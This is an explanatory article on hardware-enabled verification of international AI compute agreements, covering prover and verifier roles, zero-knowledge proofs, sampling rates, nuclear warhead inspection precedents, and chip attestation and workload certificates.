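# Verifier and prover roles in hardware-enabled AI compute verification

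## The two roles and what each side wants from a check

Hardware-enabled AI compute verification uses the chips that do AI work to check claims about that work. "Compute" means computing power. The evidence can come from inside the chips, from devices on their cables or power supply, or from the building around them. Most schemes are designs or early prototypes, and experts disagree about whether they can work between hostile states. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

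Two rival states might agree that nobody may deploy an AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation until it passes an agreed series of safety tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls this amount a compute threshold, and all computing power above it needs checking. Each state might keep the agreement if it could be sure the other would, but neither can learn much from outside the other's data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so an inspector would have to look at the code and data. But an inspector who can read those can probably also copy the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, and a copy works as well as the original.

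Other rules would be even harder to check. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya imagines an agreement between the United States, China and others with a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns. He thinks the hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden task. Because the chips and the model are both as they should be, only the content of the work reveals the violation.

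### Prover and verifier

The *prover* runs the hardware and claims to follow the rules. The *verifier* checks that claim without having to trust the prover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses "attester" instead of "prover". The prover may be a company that answers to its own government, or a state that answers to another state. For the second case, Cankaya assumes the worst of both sides: the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a similar bloc that wants to use the checks as a pretext to steal weights, code and training data.

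The party whose hardware is being checked is the prover, so under a reciprocal agreement each state is prover at home and verifier abroad. This limits what either can ask for, because a government that demands an intrusive sensor in its rival's data centres must accept the same sensor in its own, and any secrecy it insists on at home will also restrict its inspectors abroad. There is a precedent in arms control. As Shavit notes, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for certainty that the United States kept to the same limits.

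The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) replaced the written proof with a conversation, much like a lecturer explaining a proof to a class that can interrupt with questions. Their prover has unlimited computing power and their verifier has little. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, not the prover, because a prover who cannot foresee the questions cannot prepare false answers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adopted both terms for agreements about AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

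### Three properties of a good proof

*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) defines three properties that an exchange between a prover and a verifier should have. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier with high probability. *Soundness*, which protects the verifier, means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails, whatever it tries. *Zero knowledge*, which protects the prover, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

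An example from Vadhan illustrates how one can prove something and reveal nothing else. The prover claims to know how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. It shuffles the colours at random, writes each point's colour on a slip and locks each slip in its own box. The verifier picks one link at random. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes for the two points it joins, and the verifier checks whether their colours differ.

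If the claim is false, at least one link has ends of the same colour. In a network with 100 links, a single round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the cheat. After 300 rounds, each with a new shuffle and new boxes, the chance that the cheat remains undetected is at most about 5%. If the claim is true, the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours each round, which it could have made up itself. This is the formal test for zero knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a reporter who interviews a police officer. The officer has told the reporter nothing if the reporter could have written the same interview at home.

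In a data centre, completeness means that an operator who follows the rules passes the check. Hardware errors can get in the way of this. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit and cause a mismatch in a record, and Cankaya warns that a verifier who treats every technical fault as a violation will soon ruin the agreement. Soundness means that the verifier catches a forbidden training run or use. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns that the operator followed the rules, but nothing about the model, the code or the customers.

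This last aim is less strict for hardware than for mathematics. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts like a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information, and most checks disclose some of these facts. The two sides therefore have to negotiate what a check may disclose, and the prover wants assurance that it will disclose nothing more.

### Where the analogy stops

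The prover in the 1985 paper makes a claim about a string of symbols that both parties can see. In compute verification, a claim such as "This data centre ran nothing else last month" is about a physical object and its past. Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof that the prover ran the declared job would not show whether a second job ran beside it or in the next building.

Some physical evidence therefore has to tie the record to the machine. It could come from a meter on the power feed, a device on the network cable, or an inspector who counts chips, but it may be weaker than it looks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports, from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, that power readings alone limit hidden computation only loosely, because an operator can change how much energy each operation uses. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude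 hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the number format the prover had declared. Even this result assumes that nobody can forge the readings. It also assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals. Two concern what is in the *declaration*, the prover's account of what its hardware was used for, and the other two concern what the declaration leaves out.

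| Subgoal | Claim to check | A cheat that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate | The prover reports one training run and carries out another |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The prover openly reports a deployment that lacked approval and hopes that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Known clusters had no undeclared use | The prover trains a second model in hours it reports as idle |
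| 2.B | There are no hidden clusters | The prover diverts chips to a site it never reports |

If all four claims hold, no large-scale forbidden use remains. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so smaller projects can go undetected. The content of the rule matters mainly for subgoal 1.B. The other three subgoals are about finding out what ran and where, which is much the same work whether the rule concerns safety tests, military uses or the disclosure of new models.

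A prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will look for the widest. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that a regime catches violations about as often as its weakest subgoal does. If a regime would expose a false declaration 99 times in 100 but a hidden data centre only one time in five, its detection rate against a prover who knows this is close to 20%, and spending more on detecting false declarations would barely raise it. This rule of thumb ignores a prover who spreads small violations over several subgoals. It matters when assessing any single device, which may cover only some of the subgoals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), for instance, proposes a network design that addresses 1.A and 2.A and leaves hidden clusters entirely to other methods.

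### Declare, commit, challenge, check

Many of the AI schemes share a sequence of four steps, though the devices that carry it out differ.

1. The prover *declares* what its hardware did: which model ran, on what data, at what time.
2. The prover, or a device at its site, *commits* to the detailed records. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a record. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the records themselves.
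3. The verifier *challenges* some of the hashes, usually picked at random, and the prover has to produce the data behind them.
4. Both sides *check*, in some setting that keeps the data from the verifier's eyes, that the data matches the hash, that it agrees with the declaration and that the work complied with the rule.

A commitment works like the locked box in the colouring example. It should be *hiding*, so that the verifier cannot read the record from it, and *binding*, so that the prover cannot later replace the record with another. According to Vadhan, no scheme can give both guarantees against an opponent with unlimited computing power. At least one of them depends on the assumption that some calculation is too hard to carry out.

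The prover has to commit to its records before the verifier issues its challenge, without knowing which records the verifier will pick. Otherwise, it could keep those records honest and falsify the rest, or wait for the challenge and write whatever answer suited it.

In Cankaya's version of the check, a prover fails outright if it cannot produce the data or if its data gives a different hash. If the data matches the hash but rerunning the computation gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault.

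A commitment fixes a record but does not guarantee that the record is true. Software under the prover's control can hash an invented log as easily as a true one, so much of the design effort in the field goes into the device that first captures the record and the question of who controls that device.

### How many checks are enough

A large AI service handles far more work than anyone could run again, so the verifier samples. Let *p* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number of records the verifier checks. One record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

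1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the prover falsifies one record in a hundred and the verifier checks 300. The chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the verifier catches the prover 95.1% of the time. If the prover falsifies only one record in a thousand, 300 checks catch it 25.9% of the time, and the verifier needs 3,000 to get back to 95.0%. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of records falsified. A verifier who makes 300 checks a day therefore has a 95% chance of catching a prover who keeps falsifying one record in a thousand within ten days.

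The formula does not include the size of the data centre. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a thousand broke the rules, there would be 17 million violations a day, and 3,000 random checks would very probably include at least one of them, even though they cover only about one request in six million. A fleet a tenth of the size would need the same 3,000 checks, just as an opinion poll of a small country needs about as many respondents as a poll of a large one.

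This holds only if the violation is a fixed share of the work. A single forbidden training run has a fixed size, so its share shrinks as the prover's stock of chips grows. Shavit calculates the effect for a scheme in which inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for traces of past training. To have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of the one behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine about 243 chips a year at a prover with 1,000 chips and about 24,300 at a prover with 100,000. For a run of about 10^26 operations, some 400 times the size of GPT-3's, examining 60 chips a year out of 100,000 would be enough.

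The arithmetic also assumes that each check detects any false record it examines and that the verifier samples from a complete set of records. Work that left no record cannot appear in any sample, so sampling helps with the first two subgoals but does little for the other two unless some device captures everything.

### The covert adversary

Sampling at these rates leaves a cheater a 5% chance of escaping detection, or much more. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of adversary. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A malicious adversary may do anything, and protecting against it takes a lot of resources. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, described a third kind between these two, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does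 not want to be caught. They thought it fitted many business, political and diplomatic settings, where being caught would damage a party's reputation.

They measure protection by a *deterrence factor*, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. With a deterrence factor of one half, their protocol for general two-party computation took at most a constant multiple of the time needed by a protocol that guards only against semi-honest opponents.

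Shavit brought this model to AI chips in 2023, and Cankaya states that, under it, cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be only slightly higher than the gain if the probability of detection is 95%, but nearly four times as high if it is 26%. The verifier can also combine several methods, and the prover has to evade all of them every time. The prover can improve its chances by rehearsing its attack on a replica of the equipment, but a single failure in the monitored data centre is enough to expose it.

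The model fits some dangers better than others. In the strictest version that Aumann and Lindell define, a cheat who is caught gains nothing, and they note that the threat of being caught deters less if the cheat can keep the gains. AI verification often cannot reverse those gains. A state caught after a forbidden training run still has the trained model, and a verifier caught after stealing weights still has the weights. Cankaya accordingly accepts a small amount of undetected hidden work by the prover but allows practically no leakage of secrets to the verifier. This seems right, and it means that random checks can provide much of the verifier's security but very little of the prover's.

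A verifier that detects cheating also has to convince others that it happened. In the original covert model, the honest party knows that the other side cheated but cannot prove it to outsiders. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes how later cryptographers tried to close this gap. Cheating is even harder to prove between states, because an accused prover can always blame a malfunction.

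### Trust in the devices

If one side builds the meters, taps and processors that do the checking, the other side has reason to distrust the builder. A party's *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software that must work correctly for that party to be safe. Trust in a device is *unilateral* if only one party has to rely on it, and *mutual* if both do.

Mutual trust is much harder to achieve. The device has to resist tampering by both states, including the one that made it, and each state has to be satisfied that the other hid nothing inside. Cankaya treats any chip as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it domestically. Alternatively, the two sides can each use their own processor and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's machine. Cankaya and colleagues base their network device on this principle.

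For any device in these schemes, one can ask who makes it, who holds it, who sees its output and who is harmed if the output is false. Suppose the verifier makes the power meter and alone receives its readings, but the meter sits on a cable in the prover's building, within reach of the prover's engineers. A reading that is too low harms the verifier, who misses hidden work, while one that is too high harms the prover, who is accused of work it never did. If the verifier has hidden a transmitter in the casing, the prover can also lose its secrets even when the readings are accurate.

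## Nuclear warhead inspection: host, inspector and shared electronics

The precedent that writers on AI verification cite most often is the attempt to inspect nuclear warheads without revealing how they are built. The *host* owns the warhead and is the prover. The *inspector*, usually from the other state in the treaty, is the verifier. The host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a real warhead, which the host will then dismantle. If the container holds a fake, the host secretly keeps the real warhead.

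Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, so the inspector could in principle recognise one by its gamma rays and neutrons. But that radiation depends on how much plutonium and uranium the weapon contains and how they are arranged, and all nuclear weapon states treat this information as highly sensitive. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn that a leak could help other states or groups build weapons and weaken the host's confidence in its own deterrent.

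Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counts. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues write in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) that these counts were used mainly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state, so the equipment for doing so has never been used in a real treaty inspection.

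### The information barrier

The usual answer is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it automatically and shows only a pass or fail result, for example with a green or red light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) compare it to a trusted third party who looks at the warhead for both sides and reports only the verdict. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* traces the first demonstration to the Joint Verification Experiment, an American-Soviet exercise linked to a treaty on nuclear tests.

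The host and inspector have to agree on what counts as a pass. Under the *attribute* approach, they negotiate a list of required properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. Under the *template* approach, the device compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. This approach is harder to fool, but somebody has to store the recorded template, which is itself secret.

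### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector rely on the same device but worry about different faults. In *certification*, the host satisfies itself that the device is safe to use near a weapon and will not leak secrets. In *authentication*, the inspector satisfies itself that the device measures correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. (In computer security, "authentication" usually means checking a user's identity.) Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* reduces both tasks to one standard: the device must do what the parties agreed and nothing else.

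The two processes interfere with each other. The host wants to take the device apart in private before it goes near a warhead, but that is also the host's best opportunity to alter it. The inspector wants to take the device home afterwards and examine it, but by then its memory may contain the secret measurement. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) defines a viable system as one that the host would allow near classified items and whose results the inspector would trust. It reports that after thirty years of research, no system had met both conditions at once.

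### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work in the late 1980s on one of the earliest information barriers, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). It used a high-purity germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies finely enough to tell isotopes apart, and checked the results against a list of attributes. Its designers wrote their own software and used no general-purpose operating system. Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier (1999) report in *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* that CIVET verified warheads and warhead components in exercises under the US Department of Energy. It combined hardware and software barriers with rules for the people present, all meant to keep sensitive data from the inspectors.

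Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a template device that compares the gamma-ray spectrum of an object with that of a reference item. It used a cheaper and less precise sodium iodide detector, and the comparison took minutes, while attribute measurements could take hours. TRIS divided its electronics into a "red" side, which handled all the secret data, and a "black" side, which let only approved, non-sensitive messages through to the display.

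American laboratories designed both systems, and exercises under one government's auspices give little evidence of whether a rival would accept the same device. Sandia itself found faults in its design. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the first TRIS left the analyser, which sorts detector pulses by energy, outside the protected enclosure, and no software check covered the data in one of its logic chips. Sandia finished a second version in 2011, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, present a third that keeps the division into red and black.

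Other projects brought in foreign partners. For an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes and needed five computers. Its successor ran Windows XP. The United Kingdom and Norway started the first joint project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They published their circuit diagrams and software. Their second prototype measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Kütt and Glaser reviewed these systems and found that nearly all the designers had called for simplicity but few had achieved it.

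### Who held the device last

Brotz argues that a device should count as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if the two sides designed it together or it is an ordinary commercial product. If the host buys a detector from a shop and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as the host's device.

Under New START, the host had considerable control over the inspectors' equipment. If inspectors brought their own, they had to send it to the host country 30 days before the inspection. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own facility between uses. The inspectors themselves mostly checked that the detectors responded to a test source. That may have been enough for a simple neutron counter, but the host would have far more reason to tamper with a device that authenticates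 warheads.

Vavrek and colleagues built an example of such tampering. In their scenario, the host knows that the inspection will take place on a Friday between two and three in the afternoon. It alters a software library so that the device counts a random 10% of gamma rays twice during that hour only, then presents a warhead with 10% of the radioactive material removed. The total count comes out about right, and by repeating this the host builds up a secret stock of weapons material. A check of the main program would not find the change, because it is in a library that the program loads.

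To catch this, the inspectors run the device through a secret sequence of random settings, including false dates and times, and record the output before they hand the device over. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and look for differences larger than the randomness of radioactive decay would explain. In a trial with a sodium iodide detector, the method detected two kinds of tampering. The method requires the inspectors to get the device back before the host can undo the changes, and a host may refuse to return a device that has just measured a real warhead.

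The host also has to guard against tampering when the inspector supplies the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector deliver *n* copies, of which the host destroys and examines all but two. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes unnoticed at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies, which is the probability that two doctored copies both survive. If the inspector doctors only one of the ten, it survives 20% of the time, and the host would then have to notice a difference between it and the unaltered copy. Comparing their readings would not reveal a device that measures correctly but also leaks information.

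Destroying samples helps only if the examiners can recognise a malicious part. Modern chips contain millions or billions of transistors too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. The section on FlexHEG covers the inspection of such chips for hidden changes. Cankaya cites this history as his reason for avoiding jointly trusted chips, and writes that three decades of attempts failed at anything beyond extremely minimal circuits. He also quotes a published judgement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Tests can reveal particular flaws but cannot show that a device has no others.

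### A measurement that never records the secret

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around the problem in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature*. In their protocol, the detectors never hold the secret in a form the inspector could read, so it doesn't have to be protected afterwards, as it does when an information barrier records it.

The host puts an object in a beam of fast neutrons with a set of detectors behind it. Each detector contains a gel full of superheated droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. Normally, the bubbles would form a picture of the object's interior, much like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detectors to the *complement* of that picture, with many bubbles where the warhead blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through.

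Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, so the host preloads that detector with 500. At another, the warhead might add 300 bubbles to a preload of 900. After the measurement, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, the same as if no object had been there. The random scatter, about 35 bubbles either way, also doesn't reveal how much of the total was preloaded. As in the colouring example, the inspector could have produced such results alone. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles at the first position gives a total of 1,300. That is 100 more than agreed, almost three times the usual scatter.

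A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which object, including the reference warhead. Suppose the host presents ten objects, of which only the reference is real, along with nine detector sets matched to the fakes and one matched to the reference. The inspector has a one in ten chance of pairing the reference with the set matched to it. Any other choice produces a mismatch. If the measurement fails to detect a mismatch 10% of the time, the host goes undetected with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round lowers this to less than 4%.

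Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with seven detectors and two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. When the object matched the reference, the counts scattered around the agreed total as chance predicts. The experimenters easily detected three of the four fakes they tried: a mirror-image arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to detect, because chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The test used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

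A panel from Sandia and Los Alamos examined the protocol in 2014. In their *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praised the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could also be useful with other kinds of detector. But they found that the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly". The protocol shows that all the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector needs some other reason to believe that at least one of them is a real warhead, and someone has to guard that one from then on.

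The panel also worried about honest mistakes. If the warhead sits slightly off the position it had when the host prepared the detectors, its edges show up in the result. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the entire preloaded picture and can work out the design from it. Even small errors could add up to a leak over many inspections. The inspector would also want to see the equipment reject a known fake, but any rejection reveals part of the preload. The panel suggested pooling the bubbles from all the detectors before counting them, to remove the spatial pattern, but was unsure whether the remaining numbers would be safe to reveal.

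In cryptography, a record of a zero-knowledge exchange proves nothing to an outsider, since the verifier could have invented it. This kind of secrecy is a drawback for treaties, where the signatory states usually want third parties to believe the result.

### Old chips and no chips

Kütt and Glaser kept the electronics but built their device on an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 1970s processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and researchers have photographed the chip, mapped its circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The main argument for trusting the chip is its age, since nobody designing it in 1975 could have planted a backdoor aimed at a warhead detector that did not yet exist. The computer is also so slow that it leaves little room for hidden software.

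The device sorts gamma rays into twelve broad energy bands and compares the counts with a template, which takes two to three minutes. In 150 measurements of a valid test source and 150 of a slightly different one, the results did not overlap. But the team had to build two new circuit cards to connect the detector, and these lack the assurance that comes from using old hardware. The inspector would also need evidence that the processor is an old 6502 and not a modern copy with additions. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's origin.

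Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor altogether. Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. It relies on uranium-235 absorbing neutrons of certain energies. Slower neutrons arrive later, so their arrival time reveals their energy. The circuit counts neutrons in one time window where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it does not, and shows each count on a row of lights. Only 15 components carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam hides the warhead's own contribution to the counts.

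In the test, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The team has not yet tested the circuit on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. It also has not settled how the parties would check the detector, the power supply and the neutron source, which are not among the 500 components. Changing what the circuit measures requires physically adjusting or rebuilding it, whereas a computer needs only new software.

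### From a warhead to a data centre

AI verification involves the same conflict over the device. A box that reads model weights on behalf of both sides needs certification and authentication, just as a warhead detector does, and Brotz's rule about sole control applies to any meter or processor left overnight in the prover's building. The inspector's late choice of detectors serves the same purpose as a random challenge to records the prover has already committed to. Some AI schemes propose an audit room, which is an information barrier on a larger scale.

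But a warhead does not change between the declaration and the inspection, and the inspector can measure it once, under supervision, and leave. A data centre does new work every second. Cankaya expects an AI scheme to screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse sampling, and the devices that capture the evidence must run continuously inside the prover's facility. Small leaks therefore matter more. A fault that leaks one bit per check reveals almost nothing in a single warhead inspection, but at a million checks a day it leaks 125 kilobytes.

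Making the device simpler has worked best in the nuclear case, but this remedy is less available for AI verification. A device with five hundred components can count neutrons but cannot rerun a language model, and Cankaya wants the analysis to stay programmable because the rules will change. AI verification has the advantage that two computers hashing the same file should produce identical results, while two radiation detectors pointed at the same warhead never record exactly the same counts. The two sides can therefore compare results from separate processors instead of sharing one.

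## AI chips that sign reports about their own work

An AI chip handles all the code, data and model weights that a verifier wants to know about. Some proposals therefore have the prover's own chips sign records of what they did, instead of adding a separate measuring device. Baker and colleagues call this on-chip verification. The prover owns the chips and can open, probe or reprogram them, so the verifier can trust the records only if each chip contains features that the prover cannot alter or imitate.

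### How a chip produces a signed report

AI chips sign reports about their work using digital signatures. The signer makes a signature with a private key, and others can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to make them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains how chips use such keys for secure boot and remote attestation.

*Secure boot* restricts which software a chip will start. The manufacturer signs its approved firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, and stores the public key in the chip's read-only memory. When the chip powers up, a small piece of permanent code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Nothing checks the permanent code, which engineers call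 the root of trust. Building it into the hardware makes it hard for an attacker to change, but also makes mistakes in it hard for the manufacturer to fix.

*Remote attestation* tells someone elsewhere which software the chip actually started. It takes four steps:

1. At each stage of start-up, the chip *measures* the next piece of software, which means that it computes a hash of it, and records the result in protected storage.
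2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a private key of its own, the device key.
4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurements with the hashes of software that both sides have approved.

If the prover changes even one character of the firmware, the hash no longer matches. The random number stops the prover from reusing an old report.

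Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the device holds no secret. Attestation depends on a private key inside a machine that belongs to the prover, and a prover who extracts that key can sign anything. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the protection system in AMD's server processors, notes that attestation proves what code was loaded but not that the code is correct. Even with an honest report, the two sides still have to read the code and agree on it beforehand.

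### What Confidential Computing adds

*Confidential computing* protects data while a program is using it. The processor sets aside an isolated area, a *trusted execution environment*, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a rented data centre, the cloud company, the chip vendor and the customer hold these roles, respectively.

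In verification, the same feature could serve as an information barrier. The prover supplies an encrypted model and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions, and the hardware releases both only to a program that each side has already examined. The program runs the tests, and the chip signs the result. This keeps the weights hidden from the verifier and the questions hidden from the prover, which therefore cannot tune the model to pass them. The prover can also insist that the program output only a pass or fail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using NVIDIA's version for tests that two states have both approved, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

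### The path of a workload certificate

An attestation report shows which software a chip was running at one moment, but a verifier wants to know what the chip did over a longer period, such as a month. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which the system software (the firmware and operating system that secure boot enforces) signs a *workload certificate* for every job.

Suppose the prover loads a training job onto a thousand chips. Loading the code counts as declaring it, but the prover must also state in a fixed format that the job is training, and where in memory the software will find the weights and the training data.

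The system software then has to test these labels, because a prover could label a harmless block of numbers "the weights" while training a forbidden model elsewhere in memory and exporting it in a disguised file. One clue is how data moves. In ordinary training, the chips repeatedly combine their weight updates across the whole cluster, and the finished weights are the main output, so a block that takes no part in this is probably not the model. Baker and colleagues list recognising deliberately disguised models and data as an open problem.

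The system software can run these tests itself, the verifier can run them inside a trusted execution environment, or the software can sign a log for the verifier to examine later on a separate secured cluster. The same three options apply to checking compliance with the rule itself, such as a limit on total computation or a required score in a safety test.

When training ends, the chips sign a certificate that ties the finished model to the code and data that produced it. The verifier checks the signature and the version of the system software, then compares the hashes with the prover's declaration. If the prover later deploys a model, its hash should match one in an earlier training certificate. The certificate should also list the chips that took part. Otherwise, the prover could mix in chips that lack the required software and do unrecorded work alongside the rest. To prevent this, each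 chip can require proof that its neighbours run the same software before it exchanges data with them.

### Detecting a certificate that is missing

A prover who has run a forbidden job would simply throw its certificate away. Every certificate that reaches the verifier might then be genuine, and the verifier would still learn nothing about the violation. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to expose the gap:

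- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that can only count upwards, for example by burning tiny fuses. If the signed count is 41 and the prover hands over 40, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and proves that it has stayed on since the verifier last gave it a password.
- Each certificate includes the computing time its job used, and the verifier compares the sum with the total that the prover's chips could have delivered.
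- The chip limits its own performance unless the verifier confirms that it has received recent certificates. A later section takes up licences of this kind.

Under the accounting method, a prover with 10,000 chips must account for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates add up to 6.48 million, it has to explain the other 720,000. By Shavit's figures, that many hours on NVIDIA H100 chips working at full speed is enough to train PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022. Breakdowns and idle time also leave gaps, so the method works best when the prover keeps nearly all its chips busy.

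A count of certificates is also of little use if the prover can switch to other software for a week and then switch back. Many chips allow secure boot to be turned off. Baker and colleagues suggest removing that option or adding a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. None of the first three methods would reveal a chip that the verifier doesn't know about.

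### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Shavit's 2023 design had already combined signed firmware, hashed records and inspections, but only for training runs. The firmware briefly freezes each chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. The timing is random so that the prover can't swap in innocent weights just before a snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot every ten days.

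A snapshot can identify a training run because a given set of weights is extremely unlikely to arise from any other run. For each snapshot, the prover must supply a *training transcript*: the settings, the data in the order used and a series of intermediate versions of the model. At first it hands over only hashes. Later, the verifier has parts of the training rerun on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust, to check whether they produce roughly the same weights. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

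The transcript was the weak point because nobody had proved that a prover could not construct a false one that led to the same weights, and researchers had already defeated an earlier method of this kind. Shavit proposed that the prover commit to its data and settings before training began, when it could not yet know what the snapshots would contain. He saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from data it generates during training. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt.

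In 2025, Baker and colleagues extended the scheme to cover the everyday use of models as well as training. Their certificates also record the code that ran, whereas Shavit's verifier had to reconstruct the training history from the weights. They collected further tests for false transcripts, such as checking whether each intermediate model has memorised the data it saw most recently. They expect that determined attackers could defeat current chips, and they treat on-chip verification as one of six independent layers.

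### The vendor as a third party

A verifier can trust a chip's signature only because the chip's vendor confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The vendor also signs the firmware, so it decides which software the chip accepts as approved. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users of that system must trust that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, writes firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. The vendor is therefore part of both parties' trusted computing base. Shavit mentions that NVIDIA has already used its control over firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

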